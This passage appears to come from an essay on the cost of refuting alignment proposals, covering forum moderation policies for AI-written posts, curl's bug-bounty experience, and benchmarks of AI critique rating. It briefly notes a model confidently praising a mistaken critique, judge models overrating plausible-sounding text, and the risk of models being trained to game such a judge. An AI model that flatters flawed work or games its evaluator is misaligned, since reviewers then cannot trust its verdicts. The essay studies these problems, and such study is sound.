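Neither study tests the sharp left turn, because neither involves an AI whose abilities suddenly outgrow its training. Soares admits that his view has an "inconvenient property": he expects little further warning before the turn, so sceptics are likely to remain sceptical until it is too late. He may be right, but his view also makes good behaviour in today's models weak evidence against it.

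### The work a list creates for proposers

A critic can cite all of *AGI Ruin* or Soares's post with one link. For example, a participant in *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* recommends Soares's post to anyone who works on alignment and hasn't read it. This is sensible reading advice, but a critic who replies to a particular plan this way leaves the proposer to work out which parts apply.

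If a proposer needs an hour to answer each of the 27 technical items in *AGI Ruin*, a full answer takes 27 hours, which is 1,620 times as long as the minute a critic needs to post the link. This reverses the asymmetry that experts complain about, in which refuting a flawed scheme takes more work than proposing it.

A long list can also seem more conclusive than it is. If the proposer has a 95 per cent chance of answering each item correctly, and the items are independent, the chance of answering all 27 is 0.95^27, or about 25 per cent. But Christiano points out that there are many ways for alignment to succeed. If ten independent plans each had a 25 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94 per cent. Real plans aren't independent, and if Soares is right, his objection is serious because it would make most of them fail together.

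Some people who disagree with a list never publish their objections. A mathematics graduate student had privately written objections to *AGI Ruin* that largely matched Christiano's. When Yudkowsky asked why they were private, the student said that a proper post would take a lot of effort, that readers might dismiss it as a newcomer's ramblings, and that someone more established would probably write a better one. Another commenter told Yudkowsky that his angry posts made people stop proposing plans. So a list may have few published rebuttals because it persuaded people or because it put them off replying.

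A reply may also get less attention than the list it answers. The person who shared Christiano's response in *Linkpost* agreed with it more than with almost anything else on the subject, but said it lacked the "rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's list.

Critics can take back much of this work by citing one numbered item and quoting the sentence in the plan that the item contradicts. The proposer then has one item to answer instead of 27, and can reply, as Armstrong did, that the critic has picked out a minor part of the plan.

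## How has AI-written text changed the costs?

Paul Ginsparg, who founded the scientific paper archive arXiv, was already worried about a sharp rise since 2023 in rejected submissions when his son asked a chatbot how to publicise "my new theory of the universe". Data & Society reports that after a few prompts, the chatbot had produced an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv.

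A language model can write an alignment proposal quickly. In the invented example of how long a refutation might take, the proposer spent two hours writing and the expert found the flaw in 15 minutes, one eighth of the time. If AI cuts the writing to ten minutes, finding the flaw takes one and a half times as long as writing the proposal. The complaint that flawed plans take longer to refute than to write is then true even if we count only the time spent finding the flaw.

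Readers could also once treat polish as some evidence that an author had thought about the subject, because clear prose, tidy equations and correct references took work. Polish was quick to check, though never a reliable sign, as Heegner's badly written but correct proof showed. One LessWrong commenter called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work" that AI greatly weakens. Moderators of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describe posts that look worth reading but contain a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, or none. An expert skimming such a post has to read further before giving up on it.

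### LessWrong's rules

LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first post before it goes up. In 2023 they began publishing the posts they reject, as *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains. Before that, they could either publish a weak post and let users vote it down, which wasted many readers' time, or block it, which meant nobody outside the team could notice if they had wrongly rejected it. Now anyone can search the rejected posts for good ones.

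A moderator rejects a post by ticking reasons on a list, and the author receives a longer explanation of each one. The reasons include muddled reasoning, ignoring earlier discussion, and introductory-level writing about AI. This is a little like Landau's cards, except that a tick doesn't identify the first mistake. In the standard notice for posts about AI, the moderators now say that they get lots of such essays every day, that most don't argue clearly, and that they don't have time to review them all thoroughly. They suggest trying again with something short, built around the strongest argument. An author who gets this notice learns that the post didn't pass a skim, but not why the idea fails.

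In March 2025 LessWrong's moderators banned first-time writers from using any AI-written text. The *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* required established users to vouch for everything they posted, avoid the typical AI-assistant style, and spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word proposal. The time requirement restored some of the effort that AI had removed, but moderators could not check whether anyone followed it. They later admitted that the style rule had amounted to a ban on AI writing, and that they had enforced it very inconsistently on established users.

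One moderator wrote in 2025 that LessWrong was getting about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, and linked to 12 from the previous 12 hours. The moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, or roughly 25 to 75 seconds per post. Skimming each post for 15 minutes would have taken three hours a day, and refuting each one in full, at 7.25 hours per post as in the invented example, would have taken 87 hours.

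The moderators changed the rules again in March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors may now include any amount of AI-written text if they put it in a labelled block that names the model. Text that AI has substantially edited counts as AI-written, but lightly edited text doesn't, and neither do ideas or facts that the author found with AI's help and wrote up personally. Software rejects posts with too much unlabelled AI text, and this now applies to established users as well as new ones.

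The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as its author's testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident, the author shouldn't have to reply that they didn't write that sentence and don't really believe it. A critic could also spend hours refuting a claim that nobody holds.

The rules depend on Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, ran it on samples of 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users from each year:

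| Year | New users' posts flagged | Established users' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16% | 3% |
| 2026 | 74% | 6% |

Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, also tested Pangram for false alarms on 1,226 passages that people had posted before 2020. Ruby picked passages that seemed likely to trigger it, but it flagged none of them. If the passages are independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate for such text is below about 1 in 400. However, the test doesn't measure how often Pangram wrongly flags text by people writing today, who may have picked up phrases from chatbots, or how much AI-written text it misses.

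### Do the rules reject good work?

Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside AI systems, often dictates a rough draft, has a language model write it up in his style, and edits the result. As he read the March 2026 rules, he would have had to label several of his most popular posts as AI-written. He expected the label to make readers think a post wasn't worth reading, and said he would have broken the rule or posted elsewhere.

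The moderators replied that his posts were fine. The detector had scored all four of his examples at zero, and the moderators counted cleaning up dictation as light editing. Nanda asked why authors couldn't just declare that they stood behind every word. A moderator answered that people, including many respected users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they do. Nanda pointed out that moderators who don't trust an author need some way to judge the post's quality anyway.

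Another critic worried that someone might spend weeks guiding an AI agent through a good alignment study, only for readers to lump it in with text that took one prompt. The critic thought that someone who produces good research shouldn't also have to persuade people to look past the AI label. Users with a good record could perhaps be trusted to post AI-written work and lose the privilege if it turned out to be bad.

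A moderator replied that authors may use AI for the research itself, as some respected authors already do. The moderator expected AI companies to be the first places where AI does useful alignment research almost unaided. Until then, a human expert could check a good result and either write it up or vouch for it. That helps an author who knows an expert, but an outsider still has to persuade one to read the work. The moderators allow an AI agent to post without a human partner only if it has information that isn't widely known and has good reason to think that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

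The critic also doubted that LessWrong was receiving many AI-written posts. A text search of the moderation log found about 12 manual rejections under the AI-writing rule in six months, or about two a month. That is about 0.4 per cent of the 507 posts LessWrong accepted in February 2026.

But the critic's count of 12 leaves out most of the rejections. The critic noted that software had made the vast majority of rejections under the AI-writing rule. Searching for the rule's name also misses AI-written posts that moderators rejected for another reason, such as muddled reasoning. If the dozen a day reported in 2025 is a fair guide, about 2,200 obviously AI-written posts arrived in six months, over 180 times the critic's count. The count mostly shows that the software saved moderators from rejecting posts by hand.

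The critics are right that the rules screen by authorship. Moderators do this because a program can check authorship in seconds, whereas a person needs much longer to judge quality. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the rejected posts contain good ideas. Since the log is public, experts could estimate this by reading 100 randomly chosen rejected posts for 15 minutes each, which would take 25 hours.

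### Labels and human judgement

The EA Forum chose a milder approach, at first asking authors to disclose their use of AI. Some people who had used AI only for research added unnecessary warnings, while some low-effort posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited the text. In July 2026 the moderators replaced disclosure with automatic labels based on Pangram's score: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". Posts with little or no AI text get no label. Labeled posts stay up, and readers decide whether to read them.

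One user objected that someone could repeat an AI's mistaken research in their own words and get no label, while someone who carefully checked and rewrote an AI's draft would get one. Another user wanted the labels anyway, because they valued talking to people and not just reading good arguments. An expert deciding whether a proposal would work has less reason to care who wrote it.

SocArXiv, a free archive of social science papers run largely by volunteers, is less able to be tolerant because its moderators look at every paper. It accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20 per cent more than in 2024. In 30 days in early 2026 it accepted 355, a rate of about 4,300 a year. These figures leave out rejected papers, so they understate the moderators' work. In November 2025 SocArXiv stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months.

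SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (2026) lets authors use AI for translation, copy-editing, data analysis and literature searches if they disclose it, but prohibits pasting in AI-generated text. Moderators judge submissions by reading them. Philip Cohen, SocArXiv's director, wrote that they would not defer to automated systems or join a technological arms race. The moderators also expect companies to train language models on the policy, after which the models may write papers that comply with it.

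The moderators look out for grand theories with fanciful equations, "proposed frameworks" that combine several major theories without engaging with any of them, untestable claims, and papers broken into many short sections with bullet points. Most of these would also be bad signs in an alignment proposal, whoever wrote it. Yudkowsky complained about large diagrams of boxes and lines years before chatbots could write papers.

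A harder case for SocArXiv was a paper whose author admitted that AI had written almost all of the text. The author had chosen the question and variables, and claimed to have checked every citation. Cohen found the paper boring and superficial but coherent, with statistics that looked competent. Cohen said SocArXiv would have accepted it a few years earlier, so the only new reason to reject it was the author's use of AI.

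### The curl bug bounty

The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. By 2025 they were getting so many worthless AI-written reports that lead developer Daniel Stenberg tried several ways to stop them. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he first required people to declare whether they had used AI. People admitted it in three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the payments at the start of February 2026.

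In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that nearly every report now involved AI, but worthless reports had stopped being a problem. About 15 or 16 per cent of reports identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common, and more of the rest identified an ordinary bug. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, when the rate had already more than doubled.

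The developers therefore have more work, even though the reports are better. Suppose they once got 100 reports in a given period, and 15 described real vulnerabilities. With four times as many reports and the same success rate, they get 60 real ones to fix and 340 others to read and reject. Stenberg expected maintainers to become even more overloaded.

Ending the payments probably discouraged some people hoping for easy money, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Stenberg asked informally, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend. Better AI tools also seem to have helped. AI-written alignment proposals could improve in the same way, and a rule that rejects them because AI wrote them would then reject more good proposals.

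Bug reports, however, are easier to check than objections to an alignment scheme. Someone who thinks they have found a flaw in curl can try to trigger it before sending a report, and the developers can repeat the test. People still have to check the AI's verdict. In May 2026, in a post quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg wrote that a scan with an Anthropic model had reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team found that one was real, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. They could settle this by checking the program and its documentation. An expert who receives five AI-written objections to a plan for controlling a superintelligence can't test them this way.

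### Proofs that a computer can check

AI has made some kinds of checking much less work. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone writes the numbers as 2*k* and 2*m*, where *k* and *m* are whole numbers, and shows that their sum is 2(*k* + *m*), which is also twice a whole number. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic, regardless of how convincing the proof sounds or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

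An expert who receives a long AI-written proof in Lean only has to confirm that the definitions and the theorem mean what the author claims, rather than search the proof for a flaw. The definitions and the theorem are usually much shorter than the proof. The author has to make the proof precise, and AI can now do much of that work too.

Parts of alignment are formal enough for proof checkers such as Lean. Snyder proved that two rules about shutdown conflict, and because the proof concerns only probabilities, scores and preferences, a proof checker could verify it. For most alignment proposals, experts still have to judge arguments in ordinary language. To check in Lean that an AI would never deceive its users, for example, someone would first have to define "deceive" mathematically.

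### Can AI judge an argument?

People have begun to measure how well AI critiques arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects short argumentative texts on subjects like AI safety, ethics and decision theory, along with critiques of them. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target was, how successfully it attacked that target, and whether its claims were correct. A critique can be correct and still get a low overall rating because it attacks a minor point. One objection to approval voting, for instance, was rated nearly perfect for correctness but only about 0.3 overall.

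An expert took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate one critique of a short text. This is one of the few published figures for how long experts take to evaluate an objection, but it is a rough average, and the experts were judging critiques that somebody had already written. LessWrong's moderators spent about as long on a whole day's AI-written posts as an expert spent on one critique.

One of the texts tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Two critiques begin with the same sentence but then blame different premises:

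- **The bad critique** blames the first premise because it contains the word "ought". But that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone can report a moral belief without sharing it. Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05.
- **The good critique** blames the second premise. Saying that all her beliefs are true includes saying that her moral beliefs are true, which is already a moral claim. The experts rated this one between 0.95 and 1.

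Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the bad critique a score of 0.9 and praised its precision. An expert who had asked it to check a refutation like this would have received a confident, well-written endorsement of a mistaken argument.

Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to 1,461 critiques and combined it with a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent and another on decision theory. Critique rating counts for 60 per cent of the index and the other two tests for 20 per cent each. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

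Even a perfect judge probably wouldn't score 100 on critique rating, because experts disagree. The score is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, as the research group Epoch AI explains. The researchers estimate its ceiling at about 85, which makes the ceiling for the whole index 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected models to approach the critique-rating ceiling in about a year.

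A model whose ratings correlate well with an expert's may still overrate text that merely sounds good. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports how a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, rated critiques that an expert had judged nearly worthless. It rated 29 per cent of the 58 AI-written critiques at 0.9 or higher, but only 10 per cent of the 42 written by people. The comparison is slightly unfair, since some of the AI-written critiques were chosen because other models had overrated them. Still, an expert who used this model to screen 1,000 similar AI-written critiques, with a cutoff of 0.9, would have about 290 nearly worthless ones left to read.

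After the researchers trained the model on a few hundred expert ratings, it gave none of the worthless critiques such a high score. It also did better on critiques they had reworded, so it hadn't just learned to recognise the style of AI writing. One experiment used 262 rated critiques. At 5 to 15 minutes each, an expert could rate that many in about 22 to 65 hours, less than the 100 hours assumed earlier for writing a general list of failure modes.

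But 58 critiques is a small sample. A judge that wrongly gives top marks to 5 per cent of such critiques would still have about a one in 20 chance of making no such mistake in 58. The researchers also expect problems if anyone trains a model to get high ratings from this judge, since there are probably many ways to get them without reasoning well. A proposer could do the same by hand, rewriting a plan until the judge rated it highly.

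Whole papers may be harder for AI to review than short critiques. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) tested several automatic reviewing methods on papers with flaws in their research logic. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. An editor who relied on such a review might reject a paper for unclear writing without noticing that its conclusions don't follow from its results.

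The founders of a new Alignment journal plan to experiment with AI tools in peer review. They are mainly interested in tools that authors and reviewers couldn't easily reproduce themselves. They make an exception for the editor's first check, because editors have to deal with unfiltered submissions.

### When both sides use AI

AI can still save an expert time on a refutation even if it can't write one alone. If AI drafted the explanation and the replies to the proposer's two patches in the invented example, the expert would only have to check and correct the drafts. The explanation would then take 1 hour instead of 4, and each reply would take 30 minutes instead of 90.

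| Who uses AI | Writing the proposal | Refuting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 hours | 7.25 hours | 3.6 |
| The proposer | 10 minutes | 7.25 hours | 43.5 |
| Both | 10 minutes | 2.25 hours | 13.5 |

With these numbers, AI cuts the expert's time by more than two-thirds, but it cuts the proposer's time by even more, so the asymmetry grows. The expert still spends less time than before AI if the number of proposals stays the same, but more if it more than triples, as curl's reports did.

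The proposer can also use AI to look for flaws before sending the plan to anyone. A commenter on LessWrong's 2025 policy asked a language model what an alignment researcher might think of a draft post, and reported that the post was "now much better and remains unpublished". The commenter suggested that LessWrong give newcomers a standard prompt for this. Flattering feedback would make the prompt less useful, and a newcomer may not be able to tell a good objection from a bad one. But experts spend no time on the naive proposals that proposers drop at this stage.
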